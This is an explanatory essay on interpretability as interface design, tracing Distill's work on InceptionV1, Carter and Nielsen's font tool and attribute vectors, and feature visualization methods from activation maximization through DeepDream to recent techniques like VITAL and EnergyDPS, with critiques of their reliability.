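# Interpretability as interface design: Distill, feature visualization and what came after

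## What did it mean to treat understanding a neural network as an interface problem?

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network gets from its input to its output. Most of its methods produce numbers that a person eventually has to interpret. Between 2017 and 2021, a group of researchers and designers focused on this last step, asking what a display of a network's insides should look like and what a person should be able to do with it.

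They published in Distill, an online journal founded and edited by Chris Olah and Shan Carter of Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups. In the launch announcement, *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) described it as an interactive, visual journal in which readers could work directly with machine learning models. Olah and Carter wrote its central articles on interpretability with Michael Nielsen, Arvind Satyanarayan, Alexander Mordvintsev, Ludwig Schubert and others.

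### Inside an image classifier

Most of this work concerned one neural network, an image classifier that scores a photograph against a fixed list of categories. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, and it is also called InceptionV1. It takes a 224 × 224 pixel colour image and sorts it into one of 1,000 classes, some of them very similar (Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate classes). It was trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Seven such networks, with their predictions averaged over 144 crops of each picture, won the 2014 ImageNet competition; the correct label was missing from their top five guesses 6.67% of the time. A single network, which is what the Distill researchers studied, missed 10.07% when given one crop per picture.

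InceptionV1 has 22 layers of neurons, each of which works on the output of earlier layers. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight set during training and adds up the results. Its output, called its activation, is the total, or zero if the total is negative. Since a dog's ear can appear anywhere in a photograph, the network repeats each neuron, with the same weights, at every position in the image. All the copies of one neuron together make a channel.

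In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues picture a layer's activations as a cube. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. The layer mixed4d, somewhat past the middle of the network, has 14 × 14 positions and 528 channels, so one photograph produces 103,488 activations in that layer alone. Each cell of the cube is one neuron. A slice at a fixed channel holds 196 numbers that show where in the image that channel's detector responded. A column at a fixed position holds 528 numbers, called the activation vector of that position, that show how strongly each detector responded there.

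Near its output, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each of 1,000 classes. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) treats a logit as the evidence for one class, and a probability as how likely that class is given the evidence for all the classes. The distinction matters because a class's probability can rise while the evidence for it stays the same. With only two classes, at logits 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. If the second logit falls to −1 and the first stays at 2, the first class's probability rises to 95%.

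Software can compute how fast any number late in the network would change if an earlier number rose a little. If raising an activation from 2.0 to 2.1 lifts the "Labrador retriever" logit by 0.03, the rate of change is 0.3. The gradient is the list of such rates for many earlier numbers. Researchers can use the gradient to adjust an image's pixels until the image strongly activates a chosen neuron, which produces a feature visualization. They can also multiply an activation by its rate, here 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6, to estimate roughly how much that neuron contributed to the class, which is a form of attribution.

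Anyone with a copy of the network can print all of these numbers, but most of them are hard to interpret. The input pixels have a meaning (so much red, so much green), and so do the class names at the output. The 103,488 values in between have only an index, such as row 5, column 9, channel 412. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) wrote in *Inceptionism* that people understood "surprisingly little" of why certain models work and others don't, although such classifiers were already useful and based on well-known mathematics. People needed the values presented in a form they could understand.

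### Outsourcing and transformation

The fullest statement of the programme's philosophy is *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, December 2017), an essay that barely mentions classifiers. Carter and Nielsen start by asking what computers are for and give two answers.

One view of computers is that they exist to solve problems for people. The US Army commissioned ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery firing tables, and much of AI research has kept the same outlook. A person asks for the best move on a Go board, or for tomorrow's temperature, and the computer returns a result. Carter and Nielsen call this cognitive outsourcing. One of their examples is asking how an image should be classified, so InceptionV1, which was built to classify images, fits their description.

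Carter and Nielsen trace the other answer to Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could augment human intellect. Engelbart (1963), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*, defined augmentation as an increase in a person's capability to approach a complex problem, comprehend it and derive solutions, and he counted faster and better comprehension as gains in their own right. Carter and Nielsen go further. They argue that people think in representations that other people invented, such as words, maps, algebra and the diagrams of particle physics. Once someone has absorbed a representation, it becomes part of how they think. Software can provide new representations. A practised user of Photoshop has thoughts about clone stamps and layers that nobody could have had before the program existed. Carter and Nielsen call this change cognitive transformation,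 and they suggest the name "artificial intelligence augmentation" for using AI systems to bring it about.

This distinction persists in Sarkar's *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought* (2025), which contrasts AI as an assistant with AI as a tool for thought and cites studies of cognitive offloading, the habit of leaving mental work to a device.

Carter and Nielsen argue that a good interface builds the deepest principles of its subject into the way the user works, so that learning the interface means learning the subject. They expect a truly new representation to look odd, because it shows relationships its users have never seen. An interface that a novice can use at once is usually made of familiar parts, so users learn little from it. They therefore want designers to find what is strange in the subject and amplify it. Their main historical example is a 1948 workshop where Julian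 Schwinger presented quantum electrodynamics in conventional algebra, to acclaim, while Richard Feynman presented his diagrams and mystified the audience. The two approaches were mathematically equivalent, but physicists later found the diagrams more powerful.

The examples (Feynman, Stravinsky, the cubists) show that important new representations often looked strange at first. They don't show that strange representations often turn out to be important, which is what a designer with an odd-looking prototype would want to know. Carter and Nielsen grant that strangeness for its own sake is useless, but they offer no way to tell in advance which strange representations will prove important. Physicists had to use Feynman's diagrams for years to find out.

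### The font tool

The essay's main example is a tool for designing typefaces. A picture of one letter at 64 × 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe, and almost all settings of those numbers produce noise rather than letters. James Wexler trained a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that can generate images, on more than 50,000 fonts that Erik Bernhardsson had collected from the web. Its encoder compressed each font into 40 numbers, called latent variables, and its decoder turned those numbers back into an image. Training adjusted both until the output images resembled the originals. Each font thus became a point in a 40-dimensional space, and moving the point changed the font.

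Forty unlabelled dials are hardly easier to use than 4,096 pixels, and here the interface comes in. To make a control for boldness, Carter and Nielsen took a set of bold fonts and averaged their latent vectors, did the same for a set of non-bold fonts, and subtracted:

bolding vector = (mean of the bold fonts) − (mean of the non-bold fonts)

To embolden any font, the tool adds a multiple of this vector to the font's own latent vector and decodes the sum. If there were two latent variables instead of 40, and the bold fonts averaged (3, 1) and the others (1, 2), the bolding vector would be (2, −1). Adding half of it to a font at (0, 4) would give (1, 3.5). Users could build their own controls the same way. To make a serif control, they dragged five to ten sans-serif fonts into one box and five to ten serif fonts into another, and the browser computed the control from these examples, without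 anyone having to define a serif.

Adding latent vectors takes some care. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) explains that in a 100-dimensional latent space with the usual bell-shaped distribution, nearly all vectors have a length close to 10. The midpoint of a straight line between two of them has a length of about 7, a length that almost never occurs in training. White therefore blended two images by moving along an arc instead of a line. Wexler's font model kept all latent vectors at the same length, so the font tool also used a modified form of addition.

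When a user made a capital A bolder in the font tool, the bar moved down and the strokes grew more slowly on the inside than on the outside, which preserved the triangular hole. Professional type designers preserve this space because it keeps the letter legible. A naive program that thickened the letter by adding pixels all round its edges would soon fill the hole. The height of the letters also stayed roughly the same, as professionals prefer. The model learned both rules from its 50,000 examples, without anyone programming them. Carter and Nielsen consider this the most important point, because a person without training in type design could now explore fonts under rules they did not know. Their evidence is a handful of letters on the screen, which shows that the effect exists but not how often it holds or whether users designed better fonts.

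Strong bolding in the tool made edges rough and wore away serifs, and many generated fonts lost the tail of the capital Q. Carter and Nielsen also doubted the method itself, because a single bolding vector moves every font in the same direction, while designers embolden serif and sans-serif faces quite differently. They expected better techniques to replace attribute vectors, the general name for vectors like this one, within a few years, but thought this style of interface would last longer. Their other leading example, a system by Zhu and colleagues, already worked without attribute vectors. A user sketches a stroke of a shoe or a mountain, and the program looks for a point in latent space that fits the stroke and lies close to the current image.

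A less visible failure concerns faces. Larsen, Sønderby, Larochelle and Winther introduced the technique in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015). They computed attribute vectors for portraits and warned that attributes which occur together, such as heavy makeup and lipstick, would cause problems. White ran into such a problem in an online service that added smiles to photographs and removed them. Removing a smile also made the face more masculine, and adding one made it more feminine.

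The shift in gender came from an imbalance in CelebA, the set of celebrity photographs behind the model. Of its images, 17% showed smiling men, 25% unsmiling men, 31% smiling women and 27% unsmiling women. Men therefore made up about 35% of the smiling faces (17 in 48) and 48% of the unsmiling ones (25 in 52). In a simplified model where smiling adds a fixed vector *s* to a face's position in latent space and maleness adds a fixed vector *m*, subtracting the unsmiling mean from the smiling mean gives *s* + (0.35 − 0.48)*m*, or *s* − 0.13*m*, which is a smile with some masculinity subtracted. White duplicated images until the four groups balanced, which removed the second term and the shift in gender.

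That remedy works only for a bias that someone has noticed and has labels for. When White tried to make a vector for removing blur, it also brightened the pictures, apparently because the people who labelled the dataset had tended to call dark images blurry. The dataset had no label for brightness, so White couldn't balance the data for it, and instead blurred sharp images artificially and computed the vector from the pairs. Carter and Nielsen concluded that finding such biases takes careful auditing, and they did not know how to make an audit exhaustive.

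Later researchers used the same kind of vectors for audits, and *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes face attribute vectors for this purpose, with the smiling label balanced across the other attributes from the start. Better techniques arrived, as Carter and Nielsen had predicted, but seven years later some still entangled attributes as the smile vector had. *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization* (2024) reports a test on 1,000 latent vectors of the image generator StyleGAN2. The test moved each vector 20 steps either way along directions found by several newer methods, and measured which attributes of the face changed. Two of the methods, GANSpace and SeFa, had gender directions that also tracked age and race.

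By the essay's own definition, the font tool seems to only partly transform its users' thinking. Someone who drags the boldness slider gets an A with its hole intact and may never notice that the model followed a rule about enclosed space. The model applies the rule for them, which is close to what the essay means by outsourcing. Carter and Nielsen acknowledge that the principle is "merely implicit in the model" and say a better tool would find the important principles the model had learned and make them visible. Building that tool would be an interpretability project, because someone would have to work out what inside the network corresponds to the rule and then show it to a person who has never heard of it.

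### From fonts to classifiers

Three months later, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Carter co-wrote, applied the idea to InceptionV1. Its introduction argues that to explain a network's decisions, researchers must simultaneously "construct deep abstractions and reify (or instantiate) them in rich interfaces". An abstraction here is a way to reason about the network, such as feature visualization, attribution, or compressing many dimensions into few. Reifying it means turning it into something on a screen that a person can point at and ask questions about.

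According to the article, two research communities had each done half of this. Machine learning researchers had developed powerful abstractions, but they studied them one at a time and displayed them in whatever form was handy. Human-computer interaction researchers had built rich interfaces to neural networks but had hardly engaged with those abstractions. That gap left users with poor displays. The standard one was the saliency map, a heatmap over the photograph that marks the pixels that most influenced the answer. It covers one class at a time, doesn't let the user look deeper into a point of interest, and shows nothing about the hidden layers. A user can learn that the pixels around a dog's head mattered, but not that the network detected a floppy ear there and that the ear counted towards "Labrador retriever". The article's own interfaces were designed to show what the network detected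 and how that affected the answer.

The article also claims, more boldly, that neglect of interfaces had held back the mathematics. It argues that many interpretability techniques had never become general tools because nobody had needed to combine them. A designer who wants to put two techniques on one screen has to make them fit together. The article's example is attribution between hidden layers. Attribution methods of the time ran from the output to the input, and the authors extended them to the layers in between once they had pictures that gave the hidden neurons a meaning. They concede that the calculation had been possible before, but say that without the pictures "it would have been unclear what the results meant". One example hardly proves the general claim, but it is a fair example of an interface changing which calculation seemed worth doing.

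The case for unfamiliar interfaces is stronger for neural networks than it was for fonts. If a network's features don't have to match human concepts, a display that looks entirely familiar has probably left something out. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues warn against reducing a neuron to a word even when the word seems to fit. InceptionV1, for example, has several detectors for floppy ears that differ in droop, length and surroundings, but English has one phrase for all of them. Other detectors might respond to things that people recognize on sight but have no name for, or to things that no person has ever singled out.

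A designer can see when the font tool produces a bad letter, but a reader who gets a wrong impression from a picture of a neuron has nothing to check it against, because the picture is their only view of the neuron. The article's introduction passes quickly over this difference between fonts and classifiers. The authors call their interfaces speculative and discuss in a late section whether people should trust them. Their criterion is that the information displayed should not lead users to incorrect conclusions about the model. They say they chose InceptionV1 because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful", and that they did not know why its neurons were like this. This made the model a favourable case, although they expected the approach to carry over to other models and published code for trying it.

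### Where the idea came from

The sentence about abstractions and interfaces draws on two older essays. The earlier one, *Visualizing Representations* (2015), was written by Olah while he was an intern at Google. He took the vectors that networks compute for words, Wikipedia articles and sentences in translation, and flattened them into two-dimensional maps that readers could explore with the mouse. One map showed, surprisingly, that in a network that translated English into French, the vector for a whole English sentence depended mainly on the sentence's first word. Olah thought many such surprises went unnoticed because looking for them was inconvenient. From what he described as three months' experience, he concluded that such displays must let viewers both inspect single points and get an overview. Printed plots with thousands of points seldom allow both, which is a practical argument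 for interactive ones. At the end of the essay he wrote that user interface could decide whether machine learning became a black box or "a cognitive tool that extends the human mind", though he was not sure that his map of Wikipedia was terribly useful.

Olah credited Nielsen with persuading him to take interactive visualization seriously. Nielsen (2016) then developed the theory, without neural networks, in *Thought as a Technology*, which already describes and rejects the outsourcing model. The essay's prototypes come from school physics. Textbooks write the conservation of energy for a particle on a line as ½*mv*² + *U*(*x*) = constant. Nielsen drew the energy as a surface, so that a user could see the particle's motion and handle the quantities directly. He based the drawing on a mental picture that he and other physicists used but rarely drew. He therefore advised designers to find the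 private images experts think with and the deep principles of their field, and to build both into the interface. By that measure, Photoshop does well because mastering it teaches a good deal about manipulating images, while Microsoft Word does badly because a user can master it and still write poorly.

A designer working on a neural network can't ask an expert how they picture channel 412, because nobody has such a picture. The principles, if there are any, are in the weights. The Distill group had to discover the representation and design the display at the same time, using the display to help them discover the representation. This helps explain why *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* credits its beginnings to interface demonstrations that Mordvintsev built in 2015, years before the group had a theory of them.

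### How to tell a good one from a bad one

Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that work of this sort had no accepted measure of success, such as a classifier's error rate or a Go program's wins and losses. Their criterion was whether a system helps people think and create in new ways, which they called subjective and difficult to measure. They asked where to publish such work, what standards should apply to it and what distinguishes good from bad. They left the answers to a community they expected to form over the next few years, with Distill as one of its venues. Their long-term test was whether artists would use the tools to develop new styles and scientists would use them to understand things they otherwise could not.

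Nielsen later sounded less hopeful about the wider ambition. In an essay with Andy Matuschak, he wrote that it was hard not to feel disappointed, because computers had not yet been nearly as transformative as language and writing. Bernstein quotes the essay in *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* and replies that this is the wrong standard, and that even Engelbart never claimed it.

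Interpretability could have been judged by a more modest standard. A researcher can show people a display, ask them what the network will do with a new image, and count how many answers match what it does. Neither the 2017 essay nor the 2018 article reports such an experiment.

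## How do you make a picture of what a neuron detects?

Feature visualization uses the gradient to turn random noise into an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The standard recipe comes from the 2017 article *Feature Visualization*:

1. Fill an image with random noise and run it through the trained network to get the neuron's activation.
2. Compute the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. For a 224 × 224 colour image this is a list of 150,528 rates, one for each colour value of each pixel.
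3. Change every value slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Repeat with the new image.

The network's weights stay fixed, and only the image changes. *Feature Visualization* used 2,560 rounds for most of its pictures and published pictures for every channel of InceptionV1. Google's announcement of the paper describes a progression through the layers, from edges to textures, patterns, parts of objects and whole objects. Some channels in the middle of the network respond to buttons, patches of cloth or buildings.

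### From handwritten digits to DeepDream

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method under the name activation maximization. They looked for the input

x* = arg max *h*(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where *h*(x) is the neuron's activation for the image x, and ρ fixes the length of the list of pixel values. Without that limit, an optimizer could often raise the activation just by making all the values larger. For a neuron in the first layer, the answer is simply the neuron's own weights, rescaled. If it multiplies two pixels by 3 and 4, the best input of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which gives an activation of 5. Deeper neurons have no such formula, so Erhan and colleagues started from noise and followed the gradient.

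They worked with small networks trained on 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They tried nine random starting images for each neuron and were surprised that most led to roughly the same pattern. They wrote that either they had been consistently lucky or the response of each of these neurons had a single main peak. They also fed each neuron's pattern to the other neurons and found that most patterns were specific to the neuron they came from.

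The plain method failed with classifiers of photographs. Mordvintsev and colleagues reported in 2015 that they could turn noise into a recognizable banana only if they required the image to have the statistics of natural images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Their pictures of dumbbells included muscular arms. They suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without someone holding it, and suggested that visualization could help correct such mistakes in training.

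The same post described a variant that became much more famous. Mordvintsev and colleagues started from a photograph instead of noise, chose a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever the layer already detected in it. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird looked more like one after each round, until a detailed bird appeared. This happens because the objective is the sum of the squares of the layer's activations. The square of an activation *a* grows at the rate 2*a*, so an activation of 4 counts four times as much in the gradient as an activation of 1, and the activations that start out strongest are strengthened most. Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) released the code in *DeepDream*, and a small art movement grew up around it.

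### Choosing what to maximize

A neuron's activation is only one of the quantities that an optimizer can increase. *Feature Visualization* lists five:

| Objective | Quantity to increase | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | One activation, at one position | What the detector responds to at that place |
| Channel | One channel's activations at all positions | What the detector responds to, across the whole image |
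| Layer (DeepDream) | The squares of all the activations in a layer | Whatever the layer responds to most, exaggerated |
| Class logit | A class's score before the softmax | Evidence for the class |
| Class probability | A class's share after the softmax | Evidence for the class, or a lack of evidence for the others |

Most of the images in "Feature Visualization" use the channel objective. For whole classes, optimizing logits gave better-looking images than optimizing probabilities. The usual explanation is that an optimizer can make "Labrador retriever" more probable just by removing evidence for the other classes, without drawing a retriever. "Feature Visualization" also considers that the softmax may simply be hard to optimize through. A known mathematical workaround didn't help, and the article leaves the cause open.

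### Why not just look at photographs?

A simpler way to find out what a neuron detects is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate it most. But photographs contain many things besides the one the neuron detects. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that detects part of an animal's face. Grass may appear in many of the top photographs even if it has no effect on the neuron, because animals are often photographed outdoors.

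*Feature Visualization* claims that optimization avoids this confusion because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". The optimizer starts from noise, which contains no grass, and adding grass would not increase the neuron's activation.

"Causing" here refers to effects on the network, not in the world. Arms only accompany dumbbells in photographs, but they apparently raised that network's dumbbell score, so the optimizer drew them. The picture accurately showed an error in what the network had learned about dumbbells.

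Even in this sense, the claim is too strong. The plain objective neither rewards nor penalizes grass, and Görgün and colleagues argue that the lack of a penalty lets irrelevant features into optimized images.

Optimization also allows experiments that no fixed dataset supports. Researchers can follow a feature as the network trains, or look for an image that activates two neurons at once. Adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produced a black and white mosaic. The article's readers could try such combinations themselves.

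### Getting rid of the noise

Without any constraint, the recipe produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that nevertheless activate the neuron strongly. *Feature Visualization* relates them to adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The paper says the origin of the patterns is not fully understood, but attributes them partly to layers that skip pixels. Suppose each detector in a layer covers three pixels in a row, and neighbouring detectors sit two pixels apart. Every second pixel then falls under two detectors and the others under only one, so the gradient tends to be larger there. In two dimensions this makes a checkerboard, which the optimizer adds to the image at every step.

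One remedy is to penalize the noise directly. An image's total variation is the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, and subtracting it from the objective favours smooth images. Blurring the image at each step has a similar effect. Both methods also remove real edges, though a filter that blurs everything except edges does slightly better.

Researchers can also shift, rotate or rescale the image by a small random amount before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. Moving a fine checkerboard by one pixel swaps its light and dark squares, so it doesn't build up, whereas an ear looks much the same after the move. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) had already combined several constraints to get clearer images. It came with two open-source tools, one for making such images and one that showed a network's activations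 live as the user moved in front of a webcam.

A much stronger constraint comes from a second neural network that has learned what real images look like. The optimizer adjusts the numbers that this network turns into an image, much as the font tool moved a point in latent space, so every candidate looks fairly natural.

The main technical contribution of *Feature Visualization* was to change the optimizer's coordinates. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make gradual shading to fine ones that make sharp detail, and in natural images the broad waves are much stronger. The paper describes the image by its waves (its Fourier coefficients) instead of its pixels, and scales these so that all frequencies have equal energy. A step of a given size then changes the picture much more along a broad wave than along a fine one.

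Suppose the scale is 10 for a broad wave and 1 for a fine wave, and that adding either wave to the picture raises the activation at the same rate. A plain gradient step then changes the broad wave 100 times as much as the fine one, because the factor of 10 enters once in computing the gradient and again in turning the step back into an image. "Feature Visualization" also removed the correlations between colours, which it measured in the training photographs.

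This technique, preconditioning, doesn't change which images score highest, but it changes which ones the optimizer reaches first. "Feature Visualization" leaves open whether it only speeds up the search or also leads to different images. The ordinary method kept improving for as long as it ran, so its end point was unknown. With every other constraint switched off, however, preconditioning seemed to reduce the fine patterns.

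Their standard recipe combined the new coordinates with random changes to the image, and used no learned prior. At each step the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16, scaled it up or down by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to 8 more and cropped off the padding. In March 2018, alongside *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google released the code as an open-source library called Lucid. Its notebooks let readers reproduce the article's pictures with one click, without installing anything.

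### How much of the picture comes from the network?

*Feature Visualization* places all these methods on a spectrum by how strongly they constrain the image. At one end, with no constraint, the image shows anything that activates the neuron, including patterns that never occur in photographs. At the other end are dataset examples, which are perfectly realistic but bring back the misleading correlations. Learned priors, which are close to that end, give the most photorealistic pictures, but a viewer can't tell which parts come from the classifier and which from the prior.

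Weak constraints have the same problem to a lesser degree, as Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. An optimizer with a penalty maximizes

*s*(x) − λ*R*(x)

where *s*(x) is the activation, *R*(x) the penalty and λ its weight. The result is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(*s*(x) − λ*R*(x)). The penalty therefore acts as an assumption about what images look like, with probabilities proportional to exp(−λ*R*(x)). For total variation, the assumption is that images are smooth. A smooth picture may then reflect the penalty rather than the neuron.

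Zhou and colleagues add that the most probable image need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 600 heads. Similarly, an image that pushes an activation to its extreme may look unlike anything that normally activates the neuron.

### Several pictures of one neuron

A single optimized image shows one way to activate a neuron, and there may be others. A dog detector, for example, should respond both to close-ups of dogs' faces and to whole dogs in profile. Earlier researchers had tried to get this variety by starting the optimization from different photographs, with limited success. *Feature Visualization* describes a simpler method that optimizes several images at once and rewards differences between them.

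To measure the difference, the authors borrowed the Gram matrix from style transfer, a technique for redrawing one picture in the style of another. The entry *G*ᵢⱼ is the sum, over all positions, of the activation of channel *i* times the activation of channel *j*. The matrix thus records which channels respond together and ignores where they do so. The diversity term compares every pair of images *a* and *b*:

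C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} vec(*G*ₐ) · vec(*G*_b) / (‖vec(*G*ₐ)‖ ‖vec(*G*_b)‖)

The vec operation writes a matrix as one long list. Each fraction is the cosine similarity of two lists, which equals 1 when the lists are proportional. For example, in a layer with only two channels, two images might have Gram matrices that vec writes as (2, 1, 1, 2) and (2, 0, 0, 2). Their similarity is 8 / (√10 × √8), or about 0.89. Each pair counts twice in the sum, so C is about −1.79, compared with −2 for two identical images. The optimizer maximizes C together with the neuron's activation, which pushes the images to differ while still activating the neuron.

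Adding the diversity term corrected a wrong guess about unit 143 of the layer mixed4a. The ordinary picture showed two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, but they all had the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly supported fur as the explanation. They included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which a head detector would have had no reason to respond to.

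In the later layer mixed5a, the same method showed that unit 9 responds to several types of ball. For unit 55 of mixed4e, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which have no obvious connection. "Feature Visualization" concluded that single neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. Researchers now call such neurons polysemantic, and many explain them by superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. The method only produces the pictures, and a person looking at them has to decide that different balls belong together and that cats and cars don't.

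*Feature Visualization* explored combinations of neurons, treated as directions in activation space, as alternatives to single neurons. Random directions often seemed interpretable, but less often than individual neurons did. The paper admitted to having "almost no clue" how to choose meaningful directions.

The diversity term also has drawbacks. It can add unrelated details, such as stray eyes, and it can split a category unnaturally instead of, for example, showing soccer balls in one picture and golf balls in another. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) developed a similar search for batches of dissimilar images to find which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact.

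Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, built a more controllable version of feature visualization for CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. Some of CLIP's neurons respond to very different images on one theme, so a single picture can hardly show everything they detect. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes one that responds to a photograph of a spider, an image of the word "spider", and Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing.

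Goh and colleagues therefore added a linear probe to the objective. This is a simple classifier that uses the activations of an inner layer to detect one broad kind of image, such as faces or text. The optimizer then searches for an image that both activates the neuron and is classified by the probe as a face, or as text. OpenAI published the results for six such facets (text, face, logo, architecture, indoor and nature) next to a picture made without a probe. A face picture shows what kind of face activates the neuron most strongly. It will look like a face even if the neuron rarely responds to faces, so interpreting it also requires the other facets and dataset examples.

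*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* used these tools and others to examine a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image side. The team judged 38 of them interpretable and nine polysemantic but with interpretable facets, and could not interpret the other three. They had trouble making feature visualization work at all on the largest CLIP models and did not know why.

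### Did the researchers tune the method until it looked right?

An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems objects that, while the optimizer adjusts pixels to increase an activation, researchers also adjust the procedure and keep changes that make the pictures more intelligible to them. *Feature Visualization* openly recommends constraints for anyone who wants "useful visualizations". The essay argues that the aim of the visualizations was to be intelligible to humans.

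The essay compares this with a psychologist who tries one statistical analysis after another until a result is significant. Such a result doesn't test the hypothesis, because the psychologist would have kept trying until one appeared. In feature visualization, a researcher similarly tries different procedures on a network until a picture seems to make sense. Intelligible pictures therefore can't confirm that networks are intelligible inside. The essay still accepts them as exploratory research, which may reveal the most intelligible part of what a neuron does.

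The objection is most serious for the noise. Neurons respond strongly to fine patterns, which researchers remove because people can't read them. If a classifier also relies on such patterns in real photographs, the cleaned-up picture leaves out part of what the neuron detects. According to the essay, nobody had conclusively shown that classifiers don't rely on them.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), by Morcos and a colleague at Facebook AI Research, raised similar worries about the field as a whole. It argued that intuition had already led to illusory progress, with methods based on single neurons as one of its two case studies, and that researchers should turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) noted that feature visualization still lacked good sanity checks, while the reliability of saliency maps was by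 then fairly well understood.

*Feature Visualization* had partly answered this objection before anyone raised it. The paper used its pictures to predict which photographs would activate a neuron, then checked those predictions against the dataset. The fur detector passed this test, and the spoon makes the result more convincing. But the examples were hand-picked and the matches judged by eye, and the paper doesn't report how often pictures and photographs agreed across the network.

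The check is also hard to reconcile with the claim about causes. If photographs are misleading because they are full of things that merely correlate with the activation, they can't show whether a picture that differs from them is wrong. Finding out would take an experiment on the photographs themselves, such as painting over the fur and measuring whether the activation falls.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* checked one neuron, which responds to Donald Trump, more systematically. The team hand-labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees, from weakly to strongly, and the test could have shown that the neuron wasn't specific to Trump. Among images that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to him. In the article's overview of neuron families, however, the team followed the older practice and showed whichever picture,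 ordinary or faceted, best illustrated each neuron.

### Newer recipes

The 2017 recipe worked poorly on later networks. Görgün and colleagues used it to make pictures of classes for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, but the same network classified only 21% of the pictures as the intended class. The logit objective may be partly responsible, because it increases the evidence for one class and ignores any increase in the evidence for others.

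Another method, MACO, keeps the strength of each wave at the level found in a typical image and optimizes only its phase, which is the position of its crests. Its pictures reached 29%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applied MACO to vision transformers, a newer type of image network, and to directions in activation space as well as single units.

Görgün and colleagues' own method, VITAL, makes the activations in the generated image follow the same distribution as those in real reference images, such as photographs of the class, instead of maximizing an activation. For each channel, the program sorts both sets of activations and matches them by rank. If the generated image has activations 5, 1 and 3 and the reference has 1, 2 and 9, the targets become 9, 1 and 2. A picture that repeats the same eye everywhere has too many high values and scores badly. For neurons inside the network, VITAL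 also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so grass that merely appears alongside an ear counts for little.

ResNet50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures. CLIP, a separate model, recognized 67% of them, compared with 7% for the 2017 recipe, 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs. Görgün and colleagues also asked 58 people to rate pictures and describe them in their own words, and VITAL did best in every part of the study. VITAL's pictures are much easier to recognize, but this is because the method relies more on images from the dataset. For an inner neuron, the reference images are the patches of photographs that activate it most, so VITAL's picture shows much of what those patches have in common, except what the relevance weights remove.

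Other recent methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from a random start in many small steps. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes an existing diffusion model produce images with high activations. Zhou and colleagues object that this limits the search to what a prompt can describe, while many features have no name. Their method, EnergyDPS, adds the gradient of the feature's activation directly to the diffusion model's steps. It aims to draw images from the distribution

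*q*(x) ∝ *p*(x) exp(β*s*(x))

where *p*(x) is the probability of a natural image and β sets the strength of the feature's influence. If one image in 100 has an activation of 5 and the rest have 0, then with β = 1 that one image's share rises from 1% to about 60%. The method returns a range of images that activate the feature, where the 2017 recipe returns a single extreme.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. They obtained these features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. Four people and two AI models saw four pictures per feature from each method, without knowing which method made them. They rated how clearly the pictures shared a concept on a scale from 1 to 4. The people gave EnergyDPS an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92. These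 features have no known correct label, so the scores measure how clearly the raters saw a common theme, but not whether the feature detects it.

Researchers still use the old recipe for features of this kind. *SALVE* (2025) starts from noise, penalizes total variation, and shifts, scales and rotates the image at each step, much as they did in 2017. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) extends optimization to features inside diffusion models, and starts from an image that already expresses the feature instead of from noise.

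Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may bias pictures towards what looks plausible and miss evidence that the model uses but that never looks natural. The fine patterns that researchers have been filtering out since 2015 could be such evidence.

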